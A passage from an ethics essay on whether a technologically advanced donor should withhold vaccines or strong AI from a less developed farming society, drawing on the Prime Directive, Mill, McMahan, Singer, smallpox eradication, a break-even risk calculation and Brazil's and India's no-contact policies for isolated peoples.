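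### Objections to protecting a trajectory

On one view, a society's course is its own if its people shape it by their own reasons. This allows for outside influence, just as English took a large part of its vocabulary from French and is still a separate language. The farmers meet this standard if they can accept some foreign ideas and reject others, and disagreement among them is part of how they do it. A critic may still doubt that any society has a course of its own, since cultures influence each other and their members disagree. That objection is a serious problem for the no-contact test, though not for this view. But because members of a culture disagree, a donor can't simply ask "the culture" what it wants.

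A society left alone may also keep slaves or starve. Carlsmith observes that the alternative to deliberate influence is to leave the future to chance, natural selection and whoever else is trying to shape it, and he sees no reason to prefer these on principle. Smallpox, for example, arose naturally. He grants that nature can't dominate people in the way a ruler can. People don't reason their way into famine, so a donor that sends grain doesn't interrupt any deliberation worth protecting.

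Slavery is different, because some people in the society defend it. But the slaves had no part in the arguments that produced it, so the society's course can hardly be called theirs. Carlsmith's discussion of force suggests when a donor may intervene. He thinks that if a Nazi is about to kill five children, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him with a dart that makes him permanently kind, doing so would be permissible. The impending murder justifies the dart, so the same justification would not extend to a peaceful neighbour with peculiar values. A donor could likewise act against slavery while leaving the farmers' views on ancestors and festivals alone. Arranged marriage falls between the two, and whether a donor could act against it depends on what happens to a daughter who refuses.

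How a society reaches its values may matter even if there are moral truths that every society eventually finds. Carlsmith argues that even true values wouldn't justify forcing them into people's minds. A donor that thinks it has found the truth should also want the farmers to get there separately, because their agreement would then be evidence that it was right. If they agree because its chatbot taught them to, it gets no such evidence. But if the farmers would take three hundred years to abolish slavery by themselves, waiting for that evidence would mean twelve more generations of slaves. If societies do converge, the donor has good reason to use argument and example, which could bring abolition sooner and leave the farmers to judge for themselves.

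The last objection is that only people matter, not cultures, so the loss of a custom harms only those who valued it. A defender of premise 4 can accept this, because people care about what outlasts them and about having a say in the rules they live by. An old man who has kept a shrine for fifty years has a stake in whether his grandchildren will visit it. But his stake has to be weighed against theirs, and if they look at both ways of life and prefer the foreign one, neither he nor a donor acting on his behalf has the right to keep it from them.

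## Does it follow that the donor should withhold?

Even if the first four premises are true, at least for strong AI, the donor still needs premise 5, that withholding protects the farmers' own course better than any way of giving would, and that the resulting losses are acceptable. Defending this premise amounts to defending non-interference, a policy of not altering another society's development, even to help it.

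### The Prime Directive and its two defences

In *Star Trek*, the Prime Directive forbids the crews of Starfleet, the exploring service of a federation of planets, to interfere with the normal development of other societies, for instance by bringing superior knowledge or technology to a world that could not handle it wisely. Crews must obey even if it means losing their ship and their lives. The longer wording that Centauri Dreams quotes allows interference only to undo an earlier violation or an accidental contamination. According to one episode, Starfleet has let 60 peoples die out rather than interfere.

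The economist Yanis Varoufakis admires Star Trek's Prime Directive as a rejection of empire. In *Star Trek versus Imperialist Doctrine* (Varoufakis, 2021), he says it was bold to put the rule on American television while the Vietnam War was escalating, and he has little doubt that the writers meant to criticise their country's foreign policy. He quotes Captain Picard's defence of the rule, that interference, however well-intentioned, has "invariably disastrous" results. The directive's own wording contains a different defence, that every species has a sacred right to its normal cultural evolution.

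These defences support different policies. If interference is wrong because it ends badly, a donor with good evidence that a gift will help may give it. If interference is wrong because societies have a right to develop unaided, good results don't excuse it, but a request for the gift might, since people can usually waive their own rights. A request doesn't answer the concern about bad outcomes, because it doesn't make the harm any smaller.

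Picard's defence also leaves open how strictly to apply the rule. Decker (2015), in *Going Where No One Has Gone Before, Gingerly*, suggests that Starfleet may have a double standard, in which experienced officers judge hard cases by their likely results while junior officers treat the rule as absolute because their judgement is worse. Any donor of strong AI would be as inexperienced as a junior officer, since nobody has ever given it to a society that lacked it. That is a reason to follow some simple rule, though not necessarily a rule against giving anything.

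The crews in *Star Trek* often break the Prime Directive, their rule against interfering with other societies. According to *The New Atlantis*, the *Enterprise* crew sets it aside to restore peoples' right of self-determination. Peltz (2003) concludes in *On a Wagon Train to Afghanistan* that the directive is an aspiration rather than a law. He argues that some interference is inevitable when cultures meet, and that people have to balance it against the value of cultural autonomy.

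### Whether interference always ends badly

Armed interference has a poor record. The political scientist Michael Doyle and a doctoral student, Camille Strauss-Kahn, examined 334 interventions since 1815 in which foreign troops openly came between a government and its people. Doyle reports in *When to Intervene* that 221 of them succeeded militarily. Of those, 56 led to civil war, 68 to deeper autocracy and 146 to imperial rule. Some led to more than one of these outcomes, but at most 75 of the 221 avoided all three. This record should discourage a donor from sending soldiers, but it is much weaker evidence against donating vaccines.

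The eradication of smallpox is a better test for that donor. In 1966 the disease killed between 1.5 and 2 million people, according to the Center for Global Development, and was still present in more than 50 countries. The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign the next year. According to WHO's *Smallpox*, the last known natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. At the 1966 rate, smallpox would have killed roughly 70 to 90 million more people by now.

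This was interference by almost any standard, since foreign experts brought a foreign tool into villages to change what people did there. But the recipients paid for much of it and helped shape it. Countries where smallpox was endemic paid about $200 million of the cost, and international donors paid $98 million. Bhattacharya (2008), in *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication*, shows from unpublished papers that officials in South Asia repeatedly questioned and rewrote the plans that came from Geneva. India insisted that foreign epidemiologists work in teams of mixed nationality. Field workers negotiated with politicians, opposition parties and the people they hoped to vaccinate. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* reports that William Foege, who worked on the campaign in Nigeria, thought people took part more because they trusted their own leaders than because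 vaccinators had persuaded them.

The campaign had faults, but it would be strange to call the whole of it a disaster. Vaccinators in Bangladesh arrived during a cholera epidemic and could do nothing about the disease people were worried about. Officials also used soldiers and police to help vaccinate some people by force. Bhattacharya describes these cases as exceptions, and adds that almost everyone involved played down the links with the army and police once the campaign had succeeded. Someone who thinks forced vaccination is always wrong can still condemn those cases.

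Smallpox had earlier provided some of the best evidence for Picard's side. After outsiders brought it to the Americas, it killed more than 80 per cent of the native population, according to *Smallpox* (Small, 2011). Contact can kill people before anyone offers them anything, which is the main reason for leaving isolated peoples alone. The farmers have already met the donor, so that danger has either passed or become another reason to offer them vaccines.

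One success shows that gifts of powerful technology don't invariably go wrong, but they may still usually do so. A defender of withholding can make that weaker claim, but then has to say which gifts usually go wrong. Smallpox vaccine was safer than most because it had only one use, and countries could stop using it once the disease was eradicated, so they didn't come to depend permanently on a supplier. Strong AI has many uses, and countries that adopt it won't reach a similar point where its work is finished and they can stop using it.

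A gift could also do harm by discouraging people from inventing things for themselves. Centauri Dreams' *The Prime Directive* (2015) reports Robert Rood's suggestion that a far more advanced civilisation would leave humans alone, because humans could offer it only new ideas and would stop developing them if it helped. A village healer close to discovering that dirty water spreads fever might likewise give up once a foreign clinic had the answer. But borrowing doesn't always have this effect. The same article points out that Europe's major religions came from the Middle East, and Europeans went on having ideas about them for centuries.

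### Mill's rule and the people he left out

The British philosopher John Stuart Mill gives a more careful argument for leaving others alone in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859). He asks whether a free country may help another people overthrow its own rulers, and answers that, as a general rule, it may not. He argues that people who don't care enough about freedom to fight for it will soon lose it to a general or a group of conspirators, even if foreigners have just given it to them. In his view, the struggle teaches people to value their country's interest above their own, so outsiders may offer encouragement but should seldom do more.

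Mill allowed exceptions to the rule. A country may help a people fighting either foreign rule or a native tyrant whom foreign arms keep in power, because they might lose however much they love freedom. His example was Hungary, whose uprising against Austria seemed likely to succeed until Russia sent troops to crush it. He also thought that not intervening needed a justification, just as intervening did.

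But Mill applied all this only to "civilized" nations. He wrote that "barbarians" had no rights as a nation, except a right to whatever treatment would fit them to become one as soon as possible. *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations* gives his two main reasons. He thought international morality depends on each side keeping the rules, and that barbarians couldn't be relied on to keep any. He also thought foreign rule was likely to do them good, as he believed Roman rule had done in Gaul and Spain. Mill had spent most of his career at the East India Company, which governed much of India. Imperial & Global Forum's *J. S. Mill, the Prime Directive, and the Theory of Moral Intervention* quotes his view that despotism was legitimate for governing barbarians if it aimed at their improvement and achieved it.

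Mill would probably have applied this exclusion to the farmers. He would have counted a people without engines or a germ theory of disease as barbarians, and let the donor rule them. Anyone who quotes his rule in favour of leaving the farmers alone therefore has to reject the exclusion first. There are good reasons to reject it, since the farmers have law and can keep a treaty, and in Mill's day the conquerors decided whether conquest was good for the conquered.

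Like Mill, the Prime Directive divides societies by how advanced they are, but it gives the less advanced ones more protection rather than less. In both cases the stronger party decides which societies count as advanced. The Geek Anthropologist's *Interference, cooperation, domination* asks whether the criteria for being "ready" for contact are the same ones Europeans used to justify colonies. A donor that calls the farmers unready for vaccines may mean it as respect, but it is still ranking them as less advanced.

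Without the exclusion, Mill's argument applies to the farmers, but not to every tool. He was writing about political freedom, which people have to defend after they win it. Immunity to measles protects a child just as well if the child's parents never struggled for it. Strong AI is closer to political freedom. If the farmers' descendants built their own AI systems, some of them would know how the systems failed, and people who had fought over who should control the systems would notice when a council took too much power.

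Mill was also scathing about foreigners who help a government keep its people down, which he considered by far the most common kind of intervention. A donor that gave the council of twelve an AI to enforce its marriage law would be doing something similar. On Mill's account, the reasons for staying out of local quarrels no longer apply once foreign help has upset the balance of forces, so the donor could not then use them to justify refusing to help the women who opposed the law.

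### What counts as interfering

Whether a gift counts as interference depends on how the donor gives it. McMahan (1996), in *Intervention and Collective Self-Determination*, defines intervention as outsiders' use of coercion, compulsion or manipulation to try to change a state's policies or practices, or to keep them from changing. The outsiders must intend this effect but need not achieve it. By this definition, giving villagers a chatbot with secret instructions to turn them against the marriage law would be intervention, but openly offering them vaccine would not, even if it eventually changed what the farmers think parents owe their children. McMahan leaves open whether it is coercive to offer aid on condition that the recipient meets certain demands, a question that would arise if the donor asked for anything in return.

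He then distinguishes three meanings of a group's self-determination: the group has its own state, it controls the parts of its shared life that matter most to it, or all its members can take part in governing. He thinks the second, internal control, is the core of the idea and the main thing a group has a right to. Many people value it even under a bad government. In Graham Greene's novel *The Comedians*, an opponent of the Haitian dictator Papa Doc says "At least he's Haitian" to explain why he might fight for the dictator if the American marines came.

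A community's right to settle its own affairs still has limits. The political theorist Michael Walzer held that only abuses such as massacre, enslavement or mass expulsion override it. McMahan replies that nobody thinks an individual's rights stretch so far. A parent who punishes a child too harshly may be within her rights up to a point, after which other people may step in. He also thinks it absurd to describe a government that wrongs some of its citizens as a single self harming itself. Sending an army may still do more harm than good, but that objection doesn't depend on a right to self-determination.

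If this is right, respecting the farmers' self-determination seldom requires the donor to withhold anything. It does require the donor not to force or trick them, or take over what they need to control. A donor could vaccinate every child in the country without reducing the council's authority. But supplying the courts with an AI that nobody in the village understood would remove much of the village's internal control, even if the council had agreed to it.

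### The duty to aid and the charge of paternalism

By withholding vaccines, the donor would let about 5,000 children die each year. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, the philosopher Peter Singer argues that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. His example is that anyone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. Paying for the vaccines would be a similarly small sacrifice for a rich donor.

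A defender of withholding can accept Singer's principle and say that the farmers' trajectory is of comparable importance. This reply is coherent, but the defender has to show that vaccines really endanger the trajectory. The reply also changes who makes the sacrifice, since Singer's rescuer ruins his own clothes, while the donor would give up other people's children to protect something the parents might not think was in danger.

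The defender might say instead that helping is admirable but not required. Ernst Fasan, an Austrian lawyer who proposed eleven rules for dealings between intelligent species in 1970, listed self-determination as a right but made helping others an ethical principle rather than a legal one. That distinction may be sensible in a treaty, but premise 5 is a moral claim, so the lack of a legal duty doesn't refute it. Even if helping were morally optional, that wouldn't justify forbidding it, as the Prime Directive does. Dvorsky (2007), in *Star Trek's 'Prime Directive' is stupid*, notes that the directive forbids improving a less advanced society in any way, even with good intentions and in complete secrecy.

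Another objection is that withholding treats the farmers like children. The Prime Directive keeps advanced technology from societies that could not handle it wisely, and Centauri Dreams asks who could judge that after a brief first contact. In a thought experiment from the Lifeboat Foundation, humans meet beings who live half as long, mainly because they lack the infrastructure to live longer, and who think their lives are perfectly fine. Their contentment is some evidence that they don't need rescuing, but they have never been able to compare their lives with longer ones, and a visitor who keeps quiet about longer lives prevents them from doing so.

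Giving can be paternalistic too. The Geek Anthropologist argues that aid projects often measure quality of life by Western standards, and that diabetes treatments in some Aboriginal communities have conflicted with what people there considered a good life. Help should meet a need people feel they have, and they should have a say in it. This rules out both pressing medicine on the farmers and deciding for them that they would be happier without it.

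Withholding a tool isn't paternalistic if it protects someone other than the person who wants it, such as the women who would have to obey the council's court AI, or grandchildren who haven't been born yet. This reason doesn't apply to a mother who wants her daughter vaccinated, because she isn't imposing anything similar on anyone.

### The donor's own interest

The donor usually loses little by withholding and can even profit from it. A people without engines will sell copper cheaply and never become a rival. Mill's essay was partly about a case of this kind. The prime minister, Lord Palmerston, opposed building the Suez Canal because he thought it threatened Britain's security. Mill thought it shameful for a country to obstruct something that would benefit the rest of the world because the country itself might lose by it.

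A selfish motive doesn't make a policy wrong, and giving can be selfish too. The Center for Global Development notes that the United States saves as much as it contributed to smallpox eradication every 26 days, because it no longer has to vaccinate against the disease or treat it. But self-interest makes the donor a bad judge of the risks. If it says it is withholding medicine to protect the farmers' way of life, the farmers might ask whether it has also stopped buying their copper, since trade changes their way of life too.

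### Less careful donors

Withholding protects the farmers only if nobody else supplies what the donor withholds. Mill warned that if free countries stay out of other people's conflicts and despots don't, "the wrong side may help the wrong", while those in the right get no help. The Prime Directive has the same gap because it binds only Starfleet. In one early episode, a rival empire secretly arms one side in a war on an undeveloped planet. Captain Kirk responds by giving the other side the same weapons, and the planet ends up with an arms race.

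Withholding can increase the risk of lock-in that the donor wants to avoid. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a passing trader will sell the council a strong AI if the donor doesn't supply one. The trader takes no precautions, so its AI would have a 40 per cent chance of locking in somebody's values. The donor's AI is safer and would have a 10 per cent chance. If the donor gives the council its AI and the council then sends the trader away, the risk is 10 per cent. If the donor withholds, the risk is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24 per cent.

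But the council might accept the gift and still buy from the trader. If the gift did not change the chance of that sale, the total risk would rise to about 32 per cent. The gift reduces the risk only if it cuts the chance of a sale from 60 per cent to below about 39 per cent. People who sell weapons often say that somebody else would have sold them anyway, but they seldom check whether their own sale prevented another one, and Kirk's did not.

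Mill's alternative was to stop the other party. He thought using force to make others respect non-intervention was always rightful, though not always prudent. A donor strong enough to turn the trader back could protect the farmers without giving them AI. But it would have to stand guard for as long as there were traders, and the farmers might reasonably ask what gave it the right to decide whom they could buy from.

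### A break-even calculation

All these considerations affect either how much good a gift would do or how likely it is to make the farmers lose their own trajectory. Suppose, for example, that a tool would save 5,000 lives a year for 50 years, or 250,000 lives in total. Let V be the value of the farmers' trajectory, measured in lives, and let *d* be the amount by which giving the tool raises the chance that they lose that trajectory. The expected loss is *d* × V, so withholding is right only if *d* is greater than 250,000 / V.

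If the trajectory is worth one million lives, *d* must be more than 25 percentage points. If it is worth one billion, *d* need only be more than 0.025 points, or one chance in 4,000.

There is a case for either value. One million is the number of people alive in the society now, so choosing it means treating the loss of their trajectory as being as bad as the death of everyone there. At 40,000 births a year, a billion people would be born there over the next 25,000 years. Losing a say in their society's values is not the same as dying, but if it were a hundredth as bad for each of them, the trajectory would be worth ten million lives and the threshold would be 2.5 points.

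A vaccine and a strong AI give very different results, even if each saves the same 250,000 lives. The vaccine provides none of the known mechanisms of lock-in, so suppose it raises the chance of permanent loss by one in 100,000, while the AI raises it by 10 percentage points. Both risk figures are invented.

| Value of the trajectory, in lives | *d* needed to justify withholding | Expected loss from the vaccine, in lives | Expected loss from the AI, in lives |
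|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 25 points | 10 | 100,000 |
| 10 million | 2.5 points | 100 | 1 million |
| 1 billion | 0.025 points | 10,000 | 100 million |

The donor should give the vaccine in every row, because its expected loss is always far below 250,000. Withholding it would make sense only if the trajectory were worth more than 25 billion lives. The donor should give the AI in the first row and withhold it in the other two. For the AI, the answer changes when the trajectory is worth 2.5 million lives, and reasonable people could easily disagree about whether it is worth more or less than that. More facts about AI would narrow the dispute over *d* but not over V.

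The number of lives saved is also uncertain. If the farmers would take 200 years to develop vaccines themselves, withholding vaccines for that long would lead to a million deaths. If the trajectory has its lowest value, then even giving a vaccine that was certain to destroy it would be no worse than withholding one.

The table also leaves out the risk of lock-in if the donor withholds the AI. A society left alone can be conquered, or can fall under a dynasty that later acquires its own AI. Suppose the chance of lock-in is 10 per cent if the donor gives the AI and 8 per cent if it doesn't. Then *d* is only 2 points, and the expected loss in the middle row falls from one million lives to 200,000, so the donor should now give the AI instead of withholding it.

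If withholding is the riskier policy, *d* is negative. In the trader's case, *d* was −14 points if the council sent him away. Giving would then both save lives and protect the trajectory, so the more the donor valued the trajectory, the stronger its reason to give would be. People who care most about lock-in therefore can't assume that withholding is the cautious choice.

Nobody can tell whether a gift raises a risk by one chance in 4,000, which is a further problem for a donor that accepts the billion-life figure. Even grain sent during a famine might raise the risk that much, if it kept a bad king on his throne. Reasoning that could forbid famine relief because of a guess like this probably gives the guess too much weight.

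The donor can reverse a decision to withhold, whereas a society may never recover from lock-in. That is a good argument for waiting while there is something to learn. But 5,000 more people die for each year the donor withholds a life-saving tool, and those deaths are irreversible too. The donor should therefore know what it hopes to find out and how long that will take.

### Why a right would rule out the sum

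Someone who treats self-determination as a right would reject this way of deciding. A doctor may not force a blood transfusion on a patient who refuses it, however many years of life it would be expected to add. The decision belongs to the patient, so the doctor shouldn't weigh the refusal against those years. Walzer takes something like this view of political communities, which is why he thinks that only atrocities can override their right to self-determination.

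On this view, the donor may not impose a tool on the farmers even if the sum favours giving it, but it also can't use the sum to justify hiding the tool from them. If the trajectory is theirs, the donor has no right to decide that it is worth a billion lives and let their children die for it. If they ask for the vaccine, giving it to them does not infringe their right, because accepting help is one way of exercising control. A right to run one's own affairs does not by itself include a right to receive other people's inventions, so a donor that refuses may be violating only its duty to aid, though that is a serious wrong when 5,000 children are dying each year.

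The AI is harder to justify, even if everybody now alive asks for it. They can give up their own control over the courts, as a patient can accept a risky operation. But if the arrangement could never be undone, they would also give up that control for people born three hundred years later, who have the same right to it and have not agreed.

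## Isolated peoples and the policy of no contact

Brazil has practised something close to deliberate withholding since 1987. Its Indigenous affairs agency, FUNAI, does not initiate contact with isolated peoples or run aid projects among them. India has a similar policy for North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal. These cases test premise 5 better than *Star Trek* because real people live and die under these policies.

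### What Brazil and India forbid and allow

For much of the twentieth century, Brazil sent expeditions to find isolated peoples and integrate them into national life. Sydney Possuelo, who led some of them, persuaded the government to stop. In Scientific American's *Prime Directive for the Last Americans*, he recalls meeting people who fought him with bows and arrows and a year later were thin and begging by the roadside. Influenza and other diseases had killed many of the people the expeditions contacted, and others had lost their land to highways, dams and cattle ranches. Possuelo proposed that the state mark out the land, guard its borders and let the people inside decide whether to make contact.

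FUNAI still works this way. *Brasil tem 115 registros de povos indígenas isolados* (Oliveira, 2026) reports that its teams look for traces of isolated groups without approaching them, monitor the forest by satellite, control who enters, and prepare for the possibility that a group will come out. Only the group may initiate contact, and the policy does not require officials to turn away people who ask for help.

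On 16 November 2026, about 20 isolated Awá approached a government post near Tawari, a Guajajara village in the state of Maranhão. ABC News' *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety* (2026) reports that they apparently asked for yams and took them back into the forest. FUNAI activated a contingency plan to reduce the risk of disease, but told the press that it was not seeking contact (Reuters, *Rare images of isolated Indigenous group in Brazil highlight threats*, 2026). The government also called in its Indigenous health service and set up a situation room to prevent an epidemic (Ferreira, *Indígenas isolados se aproximam de aldeia e governo fica em alerta*, 2026). The ministry cautioned that a brief encounter did not mean the Awá had chosen permanent contact.

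Indian law protects the Sentinelese, who number perhaps 50 to 150, from outside interference. Between the 1960s and 1990s the government sent expeditions with gifts, which the islanders accepted. According to The Conversation, the trips stopped only after it became clear they could start an epidemic. In November 2018 the islanders killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had landed illegally, and the police left his body on the island. It is less clear what would happen if the Sentinelese needed a doctor. In the Amazon, neighbouring peoples can sometimes interpret for isolated groups, but no outsider speaks Sentinelese.

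### How many groups there are and what threatens them

Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 isolated peoples or groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. Survival International campaigns for these peoples, and its count for Brazil is a little higher than the 115 groups recorded by FUNAI, the country's Indigenous affairs agency. FUNAI has confirmed only 29 of those and is still studying the other 86. An exact count is hardly possible because researchers have to keep their distance.

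Survival International estimates that nearly half of the 196 groups could disappear within ten years. Logging threatens almost 65 per cent of all 196, mining more than 40 per cent and drug traffickers more than 30 per cent. Missionaries are trying to reach more than one group in six.

The policy therefore depends on somebody keeping intruders out. Where nobody stops the loggers, the rule against contact mainly keeps away people who might have brought medicine. Protection can also be slow. In August 2026 Brazil finished marking the boundaries of the Kawahiva do Rio Pardo territory, more than 27 years after confirmation that an isolated group lived there, and the president still had to sign the order (Levi 2026, *Vitória*).

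### The argument for controlled contact

The American anthropologists Walker and Hill (2015) attacked the policy in a *Science* editorial, *Protecting isolated tribes*, arguing that isolated populations would not survive in the long term. They thought that people stayed isolated out of fear, and would choose contact if they had full information and knew that nobody was likely to enslave or massacre them. They also argued that, since contact was coming anyway, a planned meeting with doctors present would be better than an accidental one with loggers. According to Arizona State University's *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes*, they consider it currently unethical to leave these peoples alone.

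In *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016) tested whether isolation was viable by using satellite images to track the gardens and villages of eight groups over 10 to 14 years. One group had about 400 people and was growing. The other seven probably had fewer than 120 people each, and none showed sizable growth. That is worrying, but it doesn't necessarily mean they are dying out. The researchers acknowledge that some groups may have cleared less forest because they had turned from farming to hunting.

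There is stronger evidence that isolation does not keep out disease and violence. Twentieth-century estimates put Indigenous populations in Brazil before sustained peaceful contact at, on average, more than five times the number alive when that contact came. Most of the loss therefore happened earlier, during occasional and often hostile encounters.

The 2016 proposal is more cautious than the editorial. It recommends contact only if a population is not growing and the government can organise the contact well. If the government can't do that, or if the people refuse, Walker and colleagues want better protection of the land instead.

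### How many people die after contact

Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015), in *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, compiled records of 117 epidemics that killed more than 11,000 people in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. The median epidemic killed 18 per cent of the population within a year and the average was 25 per cent, but death rates ranged from under 1 per cent to 97 per cent.

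Survival International gives a much higher figure, saying that disease typically kills more than 80 per cent of a newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon. The two figures are compatible, because one describes a single epidemic and the other the total loss after contact. If each epidemic killed a quarter of the people still alive, six epidemics would kill 82 per cent, ignoring births. According to *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil*, the Nambikwara lost 90 per cent of their population in just eight years from 1948, and the Asurini lost 81.5 per cent in the nine years from 1953.

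Death rates have fallen since then. A statistical model based on the 117 epidemics gives a rate of 24 per cent for a contact in 1963 and predicts 10 per cent for one in 2015. Each of the epidemics recorded since 2000 killed fewer than 5 per cent, but there were only four, and two were hepatitis, which is less deadly than measles in these populations.

Kim Hill was present within weeks of several first contacts, and concluded that a team could prevent nearly all deaths by treating people around the clock and feeding the sick. When outsiders contacted a band of 25 Ache in Paraguay in 1978, one person died. A missionary family contacted another Ache group of 35 people in 1979 and stayed, and no one in the group died. Missionaries also gave the Yora of Peru good care for up to six months, but then went on leave, and dozens of Yora died within a few weeks.

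These cases suggest that the result depends on whether the team stays. Suppose a well-run contact kills 4 per cent of a group, as in the band of 25, and an accidental one kills 25 per cent. Planned contact would then save lives if the chance of an accidental contact was above 16 per cent. If one planned contact in three loses its doctors and kills 40 per cent, the average death rate from planned contact rises to 16 per cent, and the chance of an accidental contact must be above 64 per cent for planned contact to save lives. The failure rate is invented, but a government that takes 27 years to mark a boundary may not keep doctors in a remote forest for decades.

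### The replies

FUNAI had already tried initiating contact. In an open letter signed by 18 experts, it recalled that its practices during Brazil's economic expansion in the 1970s and 1980s had led to widespread population loss. "There is never absolute control in contact situations," FUNAI wrote, as Griffin reported for the Thomson Reuters Foundation in 2016. FUNAI also said that isolated populations in several parts of the Amazon had grown under the no-contact policy. This is compatible with the satellite study, which followed only eight groups and found one of them growing.

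Survival International's *A Dangerous Controversy* objects that Walker and Hill's examples of safe contact were catastrophic and left many people dead. This objection holds for the Yora but not for the two Ache groups, in which one person out of 60 died. The article also warns that talk of controlled contact helps those who want to open the forest to industry.

Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?* develops this second point. The organisation agrees with Walker and Hill that isolated groups have little chance without much stronger protection. But it expects oil companies, loggers and governments to take over any programme of planned contact for their own purposes. Peru had already opened about a third of one reserve to gas extraction, although its own laws protected the land. Forest Peoples Programme wants emergency health teams stationed nearby in case a group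 initiates contact. Walker and Hill want such teams too, so much of the dispute is about who should initiate contact.

Indigenous leaders were harsher. A platform of Peruvian Indigenous federations called the proposal arrogant and irresponsible. Olímpio Guajajara leads forest guardians who patrol the land his people share with the isolated Awá. In Survival International's *Tribes reject calls for forced contact with uncontacted peoples* (2016), he says that controlled contact would be "another genocide". These leaders have no mandate from the isolated groups, but they know what contact did to their own peoples. But the growing group in the satellite study lives between two contacted peoples who fear its raids and favour contact.

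### Which reasons would apply to a harmless donor

Supporters of the policy usually give four reasons together: contact brings disease, leads to the theft of land, overrides people's right to decide for themselves and destroys their culture. The first two would not apply to a donor that carried no infection and wanted no territory, but the other two still would.

If the donor brought no disease, the danger that ended India's gift-giving trips would disappear. The donor would also have a medical reason to make contact, since it could vaccinate people against infections that loggers were likely to bring. Possuelo's policy made sense partly because the only people who could make contact also carried disease.

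The land would still be in danger if other people wanted it. Kerry Bowman argues in *U of T's Kerry Bowman: Should we contact the uncontacted?* that planned contact removes the motivation to keep the land fully protected. So even a generous donor might open the forest to ranchers, unless it also guarded the land. The million farmers would face a similar danger only if someone else wanted to take their fields.

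The right to self-determination allows a people to refuse contact even with healthy, well-meaning visitors. But giving the Awá the yams they asked for did not infringe that right. Likewise, a donor that followed Brazil's policy would have no grounds to refuse vaccines to farmers who asked for them, although non-interference of the *Star Trek* kind would require it to refuse.

Cultural survival is the hardest reason to assess, because peoples who lost their culture usually lost land and relatives at the same time. Scientific American gives the example of the Arara, who once attacked work crews on the Trans-Amazonian Highway and later became poor peasants dependent on federal aid. Their history can't show what would have happened if a visitor had brought medicine and left the forest standing. At Edward River, people kept many of their beliefs but came to depend on outside managers, so dependence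 may be a more likely harm from such a visitor than loss of culture.

Possuelo asks why the state can't protect a unique ethnic group as it protects threatened animal species. This is a reasonable argument for guarding land but a poor one for keeping people isolated, because people, unlike animals, may decide to change how they live.

### Refusing without knowing the offer

A donor that respects refusals still has to work out what a people has refused. The Sentinelese killed a missionary, but they had earlier accepted gifts from the government. Shooting an arrow at a visitor shows that the archer wants the visitor to leave, but not whether the archer would want a cure for a sick child. The Conversation questions whether outsiders should even describe the islanders' behaviour as a "choice", since nobody can talk to them.

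People who have lived both in isolation and in contact with outsiders are the best available witnesses, but they disagree. Walker and colleagues report that the people they interviewed after contact unanimously said they had stayed isolated mainly because they feared extermination and slavery. These interviewees also wanted trade, especially for steel machetes and axes. But Wamaxuá Awá, whom Survival International quotes, had a good life in the forest and would tell isolated relatives that there was "nothing in the outside for you". Each side has collected testimony that suits its case. The witnesses are also comparing the forest with life on the edge of Brazilian or Peruvian society, which might be much worse than what a rich and careful donor could offer.

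Fear can push people into contact as well as keep them away from it. In *Quem são os awá, grupo indígena isolado que fez contato*, Oropeza (2026) describes how loggers surrounded two Awá sisters, Amakaria and Jakarewyj, and Jakarewyj's son Irahoa in the forest. Awá from a settled village warned them that the loggers would kill them if they did not come along, and they went. They had flu and tuberculosis and had become too weak to hunt. They preferred the village to being killed, but their decision is little evidence of whether they would have chosen it if the forest had been safe.

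Forest Peoples Programme says it is illusory to think anyone could give isolated people "full information" before first contact. People who have never seen a T-shirt would have to understand oil companies, missionaries and state officials. This is a good objection to assuming that they would say yes, but the same lack of information would also prevent an informed refusal.

Survival International's rule is that "no contact means no consent, and no consent means no contact". It treats acceptance and refusal differently, which is defensible because a householder may turn a stranger away without hearing what the stranger is selling, but the stranger needs permission to come in. An uninformed refusal can therefore oblige a donor to stay away. It is still weak evidence of what the people would want if they knew more, and those who refuse may not speak for the whole group.

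Explaining the offer to isolated peoples would require the contact they have refused. Trying contact for a while would not solve this, because an infection could not be undone, whereas the Marubo could limit their internet hours after using the connection. News can sometimes travel indirectly. The anthropologist Glenn Shepard told Oliveira that some isolated groups keep up distant communication or exchange with settled neighbours. Bowman writes that the Mashco Piro, an isolated people in Peru, have sometimes raided settlements for food and cooking utensils. People who take a pot can work out what it is for without an explanation, but they couldn't learn about antibiotics that way.

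A donor that really carried no disease could at least try to talk to people, and leave if they told it to. The donor is already talking with the million farmers, so it can tell them what a vaccine does, introduce them to people who have had it and answer their questions. If they then refuse, they will know roughly what they are refusing.

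## Ways of giving that leave the recipient free

The case for withholding fails if the donor has even one way of giving that leaves the farmers as free as they would have been without the gift. A sceptic in the 2013 online argument among rationalists doubted that any such way exists. The sceptic argued that a society can't keep a technology if the donor just hands it over and leaves, because someone has to maintain it and train its users. The recipient would then depend on the donor until it had turned itself into a copy of the donor's society, probably a distorted one because it had no time to adapt gradually.

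An opponent replied that there were many options between giving nothing and absorbing the recipient, such as trade. The sceptic thought that fair trade between vastly unequal societies was rare at best. The opponent couldn't name an example of it, but couldn't think of a sincere attempt that had failed either. Somebody else pointed out that powerful societies had hardly tried to help weaker ones until recently, so there were few examples of either kind.

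### Two peoples who chose their tools

Japan after 1868 is an obvious candidate for a society that borrowed technology while choosing what to adopt and how to use it. The new Meiji government sent ministers and students to tour America and Europe, and it took models from different countries, such as Britain for its navy and Prussia for its constitution. In the mid-1870s it employed about 500 foreign experts, whom it replaced with Japanese graduates as soon as it could. In 1872 it opened a model silk mill at Tomioka with French machinery, and private mill owners in Nagano soon built cheaper versions that used wood in place of much of the iron.

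The Japanese used mechanical clocks for more than two centuries without adopting European hours. Their clockmakers rebuilt the mechanism to divide daylight into six hours and darkness into six, so the length of an hour changed with the seasons. The Meiji government made equal hours official only in 1873.

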